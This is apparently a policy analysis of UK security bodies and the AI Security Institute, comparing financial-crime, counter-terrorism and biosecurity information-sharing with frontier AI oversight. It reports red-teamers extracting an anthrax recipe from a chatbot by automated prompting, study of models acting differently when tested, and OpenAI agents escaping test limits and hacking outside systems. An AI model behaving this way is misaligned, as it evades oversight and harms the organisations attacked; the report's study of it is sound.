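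The National Economic Crime Centre, a joint body inside the NCA, sets the priorities. In July 2025 it published nine, agreed with the Home Office, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks. They include cryptoassets, criminal cash and "money mules" (people who let criminals use their accounts). The FCA's agreement matters because a bank that moves staff from routine checks to the nine priorities needs to know that its regulator won't punish it for doing so.

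The taskforce's results are closer to what the public wants than a count of indicators would be. The National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* credits it, directly or indirectly, with identifying 1,638 new accounts linked to crime and 326 new suspects in the year. There were 105 arrests, and investigators identified, froze, seized or began civil action to recover £47.2 million. According to the National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre*, between 2015 and the end of 2024 the taskforce helped to find more than 10,700 accounts, of which banks closed over 8,100. It also contributed to more than 391 arrests and £248 million under restraint, which means that a court has frozen the money. Some of it may eventually go back to its owner.

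Those figures do not show that money laundering has fallen. Fraud, which produces much of the money to be laundered, rose to an estimated 4.15 million incidents in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. It might have risen further without the taskforce, which was not meant to stop every scam. But the centre's annual report does not estimate how much laundering it prevented. Its main measure is the "disruption", which covers anything from an arrest to an education campaign with evidence of some effect. Law enforcement as a whole recorded 5,500 disruptions of fraud in 2025/26 and judged 616 of them to have had a major or moderate impact. The centre warns readers not to attribute all of these to its own work.

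A few operations came close to preventing harm directly. In Operation Atlantic, British, American and Canadian officials worked with cryptocurrency firms to find people whom fraudsters had tricked, or were about to trick, into giving access to their digital wallets. The firms traced payments as they happened, so officials could freeze money before the criminals moved it. The operation identified 20,000 victims and froze more than $12 million. In another case, officials at the Thai border seized a box of British SIM cards on its way to scam compounds. The National Economic Crime Centre matched the serial numbers with suppliers, and telephone companies shared the numbers with banks and online platforms. The banks and platforms could then look for accounts that fraudsters had opened with them, which no single organisation had enough information to do alone.

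Financial crime also allows a rough comparison of voluntary and compulsory sharing. According to the *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*, compulsory suspicious activity reports helped deny criminals £230.4 million of assets in the financial year ending in 2023, or 36% of the total for that year. JMLIT, which is voluntary, took nearly ten years to reach £248 million. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the same case can appear in both, but the compulsory system evidently denies criminals a lot of money.

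It also produces a large number of reports. A bank can be prosecuted for reporting too little but faces little risk for reporting too much, so it tends to report anything doubtful and leave the police to sort through it. The National Economic Crime Centre now wants fewer low-value reports and more joint analysis. In its Data Fusion project, eight large banks combine selected customer data with police data, and some lend staff to analyse it. The pilot produced 338 reports for investigators in 2024–25 and identified £66 million in restrained assets, according to Gherson's *The Economic Crime Levy Report 2024–25*.

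The weaknesses of the system are mostly organisational. The Home Office found that firms rarely used their power to file joint reports, mainly because they had to notify the NCA before sharing anything. A 2023 law protects regulated firms when they share customer information with one another, but they rarely use its provision for sharing through an intermediary. Many firms remain cautious even where the law protects them. The Home Office also concluded that information sharing on economic crime has "no clear system leader", eight years after the government created a centre to coordinate the system.

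University of Manchester researchers heard much the same from 22 senior officials and private-sector partners, according to *Everyone's problem, nobody's job* (Police Professional, 2026). Each partner has its own legal duties and targets, so joint work competes with whatever its managers measure. Some interviewees said that gathering information could take months when it should take days. The researchers doubted that a reorganisation would solve this. Making the partners formally accountable to the centre would create another agency, while leaving them free would make the centre depend on goodwill that may disappear when someone changes job. A government that wants to bring others together on AI will face the same choice.

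### Counter-terrorism

The British state can do more by itself against terrorism than in any other security field. Ministers use intelligence assessments, including those of the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, to set priorities through CONTEST, a strategy that dates from 2003. Its four parts are Pursue (stopping attacks), Prevent (stopping people from becoming terrorists), Protect (making targets harder to hit) and Prepare (limiting the damage). The National Economic Crime Centre has since adopted the same four headings.

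Counter-terrorism law also places duties on the public and on public services. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who withholds information that they know could help to prevent an attack commits an offence, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Since 2015 schools, hospitals and councils have had a legal duty to consider the risk of people being drawn into terrorism. They can refer someone they are worried about to the Prevent programme, where police and other officials decide whether to offer help.

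McCallum said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. Because these plots were stopped shortly before an attack, the count is about as close to a measure of prevented harm as security statistics get, although outsiders cannot check how MI5 decides which plots are late-stage. But it mainly measures the work of the state's own officers, and it doesn't show how many plots were discovered because a teacher or a technology company reported something.

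The usual statistic for Prevent is the number of referrals, which was 6,922 in England and Wales in the year to March 2024. A high number could mean that radicalisation is growing or that teachers are more alert. Nor does a referral guarantee that an attack will be prevented. Between 2019 and 2021, a school referred the future Southport killer to Prevent three times, and officials closed the case each time. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class. A government review later concluded that officials had closed the case too early. The information had reached the right people, so better sharing would not have helped.

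Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, under heavy pressure from European governments. Its members share a database of "hashes", short codes that a program calculates from an image or video and that work like fingerprints. When one company finds a beheading video, it can add the hash to the database without passing on the video. The other companies check new uploads against the database. A match means that the file resembles known terrorist material, and each company decides for itself whether to remove it. By 2022 the database held roughly two million hashes.

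The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 showed the value and limits of this approach. The killer broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. About 300,000 therefore got onto the site before they were removed. Users had cropped or re-recorded the video so that its fingerprint changed, and Facebook added more than 800 different versions to the shared database.

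Three years later a gunman in Buffalo, New York, streamed his attack on Twitch, which cut off the broadcast in under two minutes. Someone had already saved a copy, and one upload on a smaller site, Streamable, drew more than three million views. The video's spread again depended on the site with the weakest controls. The large companies can keep a video off their own sites, but people will still share links to copies elsewhere.

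Sharing can also spread mistakes. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that when platforms rely on a common list, a wrong decision by one can silence someone on all of them, and the public has little chance of finding out. Governments have meanwhile added legal duties. Since 2022 the EU has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom the power to fine platforms that fail to deal with illegal material. After years of voluntary guidance for physical venues, and a campaign by the mother of a victim of the Manchester Arena bombing, Parliament also passed a law in 2025 that will require larger venues to plan for an attack.

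### Biosecurity

Researchers can now get a virus's genes without growing the virus. They enter a DNA sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the DNA and posts it to them. This saves medical researchers a lot of time, but it could also help someone rebuild a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample. In 2006 a journalist at The Guardian ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a home address.

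Responsible gene synthesis companies now screen their orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check whether the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason for wanting it. Several large suppliers agreed on common rules in 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Government guidance shapes what companies look for, and companies can pass suspicious orders to the police. The UK published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

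Checking orders costs money and annoys honest customers, so when screening is voluntary, a company that skips it can sell more cheaply and deliver faster. The US government tried to fix this in April 2024 with a rule that scientists using federal research money should buy only from suppliers that screen. The rule would not have covered privately funded buyers, but it gave suppliers a good reason to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025.

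The most useful evidence comes from people who tested security measures by trying to get past them. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise them. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the suppliers had sent the pieces. The test is good evidence that the suppliers' screening was weak, because the result didn't depend on what any company reported about itself.

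Microsoft researchers found another gap and had more success in closing it. In *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues described using AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, changing the genetic sequences in ways that might still leave the proteins working. Screening software missed many of the new versions. The researchers told its developers in confidence and worked with them on a fix before publishing. After the fix, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to be dangerous. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

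There is no known attack with a virus built from mail-order DNA. Screening may have deterred some people. But very few people have both the skill and the wish to attempt such an attack, so there might have been none even without screening.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

For misuse, the comparison holds fairly well. An AI company that sees a suspicious account is much like a bank that sees odd payments but doesn't know about the drug deal behind them. JMLIT shows that combining a company's records with what the state knows can produce arrests. The older cyber schemes are not yet obsolete, because according to techUK, the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had not created a new class of attack.

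The US government has already applied the cyber model to AI. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier AI to help find and check software flaws and coordinates the fixes. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse cannot order anyone to make repairs. At the launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. That is a serious omission, since attackers would want to steal a list of unrepaired flaws.

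Gold Eagle shares some of the old problems. Industry groups told House leaders in July that it relied on the protections of the 2015 law, which has repeatedly come close to expiring. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that banks that submit their flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government had promised too much, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. If officials want to avoid repeating the problems of Automated Indicator Sharing, they should publish how many flaws owners repaired and how quickly, as well as how many were submitted.

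The comparison gets weaker when the threat comes from the frontier models themselves, partly because there are so few developers. A minister can get all the important ones into one room, but each refusal to cooperate does much more damage. If one of JMLIT's 200 members leaves, the police lose one view of the financial system, whereas if one of five leading developers stops cooperating, officials may know almost nothing about a fifth of the most capable models. The American indicator scheme lost most of its volume when a single agency pulled out, and AI cooperation depends just as heavily on individual participants from the start.

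Where companies are based also affects how much pressure a government can put on them. British banks talk to the police partly because they must file reports anyway and because a regulator can take away their licence. Those powers back up the voluntary taskforce. The UK has no such licence to take away from frontier AI developers, which are mostly American. The forum that platforms set up against terrorist content is a closer parallel, since its founders were also American companies. They acted when several governments threatened legislation at the same time, and Britain could hardly have achieved that alone.

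AI misuse also lacks a good equivalent of the fingerprint. Organisations can tell each other exactly which bank account number or which known terrorist video's hash to look for. A person who wants help with a weapon can phrase the request in thousands of ways, or split it into innocent-looking questions for different models. Companies can still share account details and descriptions of methods, but a computer can't check those against a list as easily. Even in biosecurity, which has good lists, Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI can produce dangerous sequences that aren't on them.

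Legal protection is also patchier. A 2023 law protects British banks and other firms regulated to prevent money laundering when they share customer information. The Home Office noted that technology platforms have no equivalent protection, and an AI developer would normally be in the same position. Two developers that wanted to warn each other about a customer would have to work out the legal risk themselves.

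The largest difference from other security fields is that the AI product itself may be the source of the threat. A bank that reports a money launderer is reporting someone else's crime. When OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government website, OpenAI had the best information about the incident and was also responsible for the agent. Laws that protect firms from being sued over what they share make sense when those firms are victims or bystanders. The same protection could look more like an amnesty for a developer reporting its own model's behaviour, but without some protection the developer has a reason to keep quiet. Software companies have faced a milder form of this problem for decades when they find flaws in their own programs.

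DNA synthesis is the closest precedent because its suppliers, like AI developers, sell the product that could be dangerous. The evidence from this field is unusually clear because outsiders could test suppliers by placing orders. AISI can similarly test a model that is already on sale, but the developer must give it access to test one before release.

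## Which bodies has the UK set up for frontier AI, and who does what?

AISI and its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, have both relied on developers' consent. The government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, and the leading AI companies promised it priority access to their models. Rishi Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street that year. He recalled in an interview carried by The Indian Express that they said the pace of progress had surprised even them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak turned the Taskforce's research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

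The Taskforce had also looked for ways to use AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the institute could concentrate on risk. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It would test models, do research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

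### Legal basis and powers

Ministers set up AISI inside a department, without an Act of Parliament, and announced it in a policy paper. Later ministers could therefore change its name, remit and department without passing a law.

AISI also has no legal powers over developers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. Kyle repeated the point in Munich in 2025 to an audience that included American officials and companies, promising that testing was no barrier to selling a model in Britain.

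MPs and peers have kept asking whether this is enough. In October 2025, a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd, answering for the government in *AI Security Institute* (2025), pointed to existing regulators, as Narayan did again in May 2026. The question became harder to answer in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Writing to another committee later that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

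### How AISI tests a model

A test starts when the developer agrees to give AISI access, if possible before public release. In October 2026 AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon on those terms. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister had told the House of Lords in June that AISI got early access because developers respected it.

The respect AISI had earned did not guarantee it access to new models. In September Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI confirmed in a letter that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Narayan then spent several weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies to "retain access", in the minister's words, quoted by The Tribune. A British tester therefore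 needs the developer's consent and, in practice, at least the tolerance of the developer's government.

Once they have the model, AISI's staff have to decide which harms to look for. DSIT started with four areas:

- abilities that could help someone commit crimes or build weapons
- effects on society
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

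Some of these tests need secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and governments don't publish that. DSIT gave this as one reason for having a state tester. It said that only governments could run tests that touched on national security, and that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models.

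The staff then measure what the model can do. They may give it science questions or a practice network to attack, like the 32-step one that Mythos completed in April. Kyle said that 2024 was the first year in which models answered sets of chemistry and biology questions as well as someone with a PhD. A high score on such questions doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, but it helps AISI decide where to look more closely.

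Safeguards need a separate test, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the answer. In spring 2026 a reporter watched four AISI specialists ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. The time needed to get past them is therefore more informative than whether it is possible, because a safeguard that delays experts for weeks will stop most amateurs.

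AISI also studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently during the test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, good results would be weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told a reporter that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. AISI can check whether a fix works, but the developer decides whether to delay the release in the meantime.

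AISI publishes research, including its results on Mythos, but it shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies. DSIT promised in 2023 to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public. Kyle said in 2025 that AISI would test models from any country, and that the government would share those results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published method for defeating a safeguard would help attackers as well as the developer. But it means that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company ignored a warning.

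When Davies's team breaks a safeguard, it proves that the safeguard can fail, but if the team doesn't break it, someone with more time or a better method still might. DSIT acknowledged from the start that tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities, and said that evaluations were not pass-or-fail exams.

### Money and size

AISI's staff of about 100 come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express put AISI's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million), compared with about $10 million for its American counterpart in 2026. The American figure covers a single year, so the almost 50-fold difference is misleading. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) compares annual budgets and puts the American one at about an eighth of AISI's. On that basis, AISI spends around $80 million (£60 million)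 a year, and the £360 million would last six years.

In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI, about two years of spending at that rate.

The US AI Safety Institute has also changed its name. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by November 2026 Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, it and Singapore's institute each have an agreement with AISI on AI security. AISI also coordinates an international network of government bodies that work on methods for testing AI.

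But budgets are a poor guide to influence here. The US government has the leading developers within its jurisdiction and has already used export controls to cut off foreign users. It can affect what AISI gets to test, while AISI has no similar power over the American centre. Britain's extra money has bought expertise, which gives American companies and officials a reason to cooperate but doesn't oblige them to.

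Both bodies are tiny compared with the companies. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that one peer, Mike Dixon, estimated in July 2026 that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year. That is roughly 8,000 times AISI's annual budget. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so AISI doesn't need to match the companies' spending, but it does have to keep up with the number of models and how much each can do.

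### The dispute over the new name

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025, days after a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised work on AI safety. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute would also get a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

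The word "security" in AISI's new name has a broader meaning than in DSIT's 2023 paper, which defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers and AI safety as preventing harm of any kind. Under those definitions, most of AISI's work would not have counted as security.

Critics objected mainly to the AI Security Institute dropping its focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to harms people had already suffered in scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. UKAuthority's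 *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

The government replied that little had changed. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities AISI's staff had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. A DSIT spokesperson went further and claimed that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

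The spokesperson was wrong about bias. DSIT's 2023 paper listed effects on society as one of the institute's four evaluation priorities, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. But DSIT had not listed freedom of speech among those priorities, so Kyle was ruling out something the institute had never planned to test. Hogarth's version is the easiest to defend, because the other three priorities all concerned misuse, safeguards or loss of control, and a team can focus on security while formally having other duties.

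The change was also narrower than some of the criticism implied, because the work AISI dropped was mostly on discrimination. Its next research agenda still covered widespread social disruption and the manipulation of opinion, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Later in 2025, AISI published a study showing that chatbots could shift people's political views.

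There is a reasonable case for giving bias testing to a body other than AISI. AISI has about 100 specialists and access to secrets that few other testers can see, but neither helps much in finding out whether a recruitment tool rejects too many women. Whether such a tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and equality law already applies to the employer. However, thousands of employers may build their tools on the same frontier model. If that model is biased, each regulator sees only a few of the consequences, and none examines the model before release.

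The government's answer therefore depended on what would replace AISI's work. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a DSIT competition that funded ways to reduce bias, and a DSIT programme to help businesses check their AI systems. Neither gave a public body the job of testing frontier models for discrimination, and DSIT lasted only another 17 months.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different complaint. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military uses of frontier AI, but warned that superficial checks could make unsafe systems look ready for use, and wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". The announcement also included a new agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services, which gave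 some grounds for concern. A government that hopes to buy a company's products has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as does an institute that needs the company's permission to test them.

AISI has some protection against this. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government, at considerable personal cost. That removed his conflict of interest, but AISI still needs access. Others thought AISI's change of name hardly mattered. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, who leads the American campaign group ARI, as saying the work had to continue whatever the "title above the door".

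### Where AISI fits among the other bodies

AISI knows a lot about models and much less about weapons, criminals and foreign spies, so it works with organisations that specialise in those. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah's committee that AISI's scientists collaborate with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess whether models could help with science that has both peaceful and harmful uses. AISI uses the NCSC's expertise on hacking and works with the Home Office on crime. It also shares information with the national security agencies and Britain's allies.

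Suppose AISI's testers find that a new model gives unusually detailed help with growing a dangerous bacterium. Dstl's scientists can judge whether the instructions would work. Intelligence officers may know whether any group has been trying to grow it. The developer can change the safeguards, and the police can investigate a customer who has asked for the same help. If the testers instead find that the model is better at breaking into hospital networks, the NCSC can warn hospitals and tell them what to fix.

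Staff also carry knowledge between these organisations. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in spring 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. Such appointments make it easier to share secrets but may make AISI less inclined to publish.

The table shows the main bodies in December 2026, including some that existed long before frontier AI.

| Body | Where it sits | Who answers for it | Main task | Power over AI developers |
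|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Minister for AI | Tests frontier models and their safeguards | None; tests by agreement |
| AI Taskforce | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Minister for AI | Directs the government's AI strategy | None |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Business department | Minister for AI | Invests in British AI companies | Only what it can negotiate as an investor |
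| NCSC | GCHQ | Foreign Secretary | Advises on cyber defence and helps with serious attacks | None; gives advice |
| AI Threat Assessment Centre | MI5 | Home Secretary | Produces shared assessments of AI threats | None |
| Dstl | Ministry of Defence | Defence Secretary | Provides scientific advice on defence and security | None |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Partnership of government, universities and industry | Several departments | Carries out research on AI security | None |
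| National Crime Agency | Separate department without its own minister | Home Secretary | Investigates serious and organised crime | Can investigate crimes; cannot vet models |
| Ofcom | Independent regulator | Culture Secretary, for online safety policy | Enforces online safety law | Can fine services over illegal content; cannot vet models |

None of these bodies can veto the release of a frontier model. The two with real legal powers, the National Crime Agency and Ofcom, mostly act after someone has committed a crime or a service has failed in its duties.

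The UK is adding more bodies. Healey's October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £70 million for a centre that will search critical infrastructure and the wider economy for software weaknesses. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) also lists an NCSC centre for AI and cyber security in Manchester.

The lab shows how far new state bodies still depend on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it. The centre for software weaknesses could duplicate existing work, because the NCSC already warns organisations about signs of an attack and another central service already finds weaknesses in government systems. Unless ministers divide the work clearly, a hospital could get three official warnings about the same flaw and not know which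 to deal with first.

### Which minister answers for what

Until July 2026, Narayan was a junior minister in DSIT responsible for both AISI and online safety (UK government, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*), and answered to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall.

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and broke up the department. The Cabinet Office took over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Most of the work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, and online safety and disinformation went to the culture department.

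Narayan was promoted to minister of state and became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet. His post is split between two departments. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists "AI strategy" and AISI under the Cabinet Office, and "AI policy" and Sovereign AI under the business department. The line between strategy and policy isn't obvious. This may not matter much while one person holds both roles, but a future prime minister could give them to two ministers with different interests, one wanting to attract AI companies and the other to examine them.

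A new AI Taskforce directs the overall strategy. Like the Taskforce of 2023, it also works on bringing AI into public services, but AISI still tests the models. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chairs the Taskforce, which works alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. AISI therefore sits alongside officials whose job is to get more people using AI, much as it did when it shared a department with the teams promoting the industry.

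Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported that Dan Jarvis is still security minister and leads the programme to improve the government's own cyber defences. The Home Secretary still answers for MI5 and the Foreign Secretary for GCHQ. So if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, Narayan would answer for the testing of the model, the Foreign Secretary would answer for the NCSC's advice, and the Health Secretary would have to explain what had happened to the patients.

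Many people who knew the old department disliked the change. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer, told the Lords that a new organisation would take 12 months to settle down, equivalent to three generations of frontier models. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. AISI's leadership did change that year. Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont as director by September, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up full-time work at the end of that month to become vice-chair. But the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes Leung's decision to personal circumstances, so the decision is weak evidence for Hogarth's warning.

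The move did bring AISI closer to the prime minister. In late November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control it.

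Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, had AISI publish it, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by the prime minister. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards and that Burnham offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries. Within days, a body without legal powers had helped set the prime minister's agenda. Such influence lasts only while a prime minister wants to listen, and it could tempt ministers to seek scientific backing for plans they have already made.

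Parliament has had more trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained in September that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI and waited almost two months for a date, which then fell in a parliamentary recess. When AISI's website published the letter to Burnham, it still described AISI as part of the department that Burnham had abolished four months earlier.

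## Who decides which AI threats matter most?

AISI's directors sent their warning straight to the prime minister. Most threat advice first passes through analysts, who reduce thousands of reports to a few judgements. The analysts cannot give orders, but their judgements influence what hospitals, banks and police forces prepare for, and a threat they leave out may get no money.

### From a report to a ranking

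The first sign of an AI threat might come from an intercepted message, a police case, AISI's testing or a company's report of a strange customer. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists, in countries it did not name, had tried to use its Claude chatbot for research that might have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. In one case, according to Enikos' *MI5*, researchers used Claude to design experiments on adapting a highly pathogenic bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic could read the requests, but intelligence officers would have to determine whether the scientists were making vaccines or weapons.

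Analysts can only assess incidents that someone has noticed and reported. On the day MI5 announced its AI centre, OpenAI told MPs that more cases of rogue AI might come to light, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026).

Officials then sort the reports by seriousness. According to figures in ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in about 18% of cases and judged under 5% nationally significant.

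What remains goes into an "all-source" assessment. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the NCSC's outlook to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Each kind of source helps check the others. An intercepted message may show that a gang wants to use AI to write malware, but the gang could be boasting. Testing the AI model can show whether the plan is technically possible, and a police case can show whether anyone has already tried it.

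Analysts also have to say how likely a threat is, in terms that all readers will understand the same way. The NCSC uses an official "probability yardstick" for all its judgements, in which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, "likely" means 55% to 75%, and "remote chance" means up to 5%. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, which leaves a chance of roughly 10% to 20% that they would not. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency considered it only "likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale.

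Ranking threats requires estimates of both harm and probability. Suppose analysts see an 85% chance of an AI-assisted ransomware attack on a group of hospitals next year, costing £50 million, and a 1% chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, costing £100 billion. Multiplying cost by probability gives £42.5 million for the ransomware attack and £1 billion for the biological attack, so the biological attack ranks far higher. But if its true probability is one in 5,000, its figure falls to £20 million and the order reverses. The yardstick labels both probabilities for the biological attack a "remote chance". It is too coarse for rare disasters, where small differences in probability matter most, and nobody has good figures for their probability.

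### From one speech to the next

McCallum discussed AI late in his October 2025 speech on threats to Britain, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, according to the text reprinted as Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). He said MI5 also had to "scope out the next frontier", meaning possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human control. He denied forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and did not promise a new body, but said MI5, GCHQ and AISI would think hard about the problem. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on rogue AI.

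By the next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, part of the future risk had already arrived, as AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems. MI5's specialist teams study how Britain's adversaries might act over the next five years. According to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, McCallum said these teams were finding that AI had shortened those timescales. He announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which MI5 had launched earlier in the year, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

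AITAC is based at MI5's London headquarters and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC. McCallum says its task is to "separate the bluster from the realities". Exaggerated claims about AI are common, and they come from officials seeking funding as well as from companies selling models.

McCallum also said that AITAC would give the government "a single version of the truth", Constantin reported. He wanted to stop departments from offering competing views. For example, a water company that read what ministers and Ofcom wrote about Mythos in April 2026 would not have known how worried to be.

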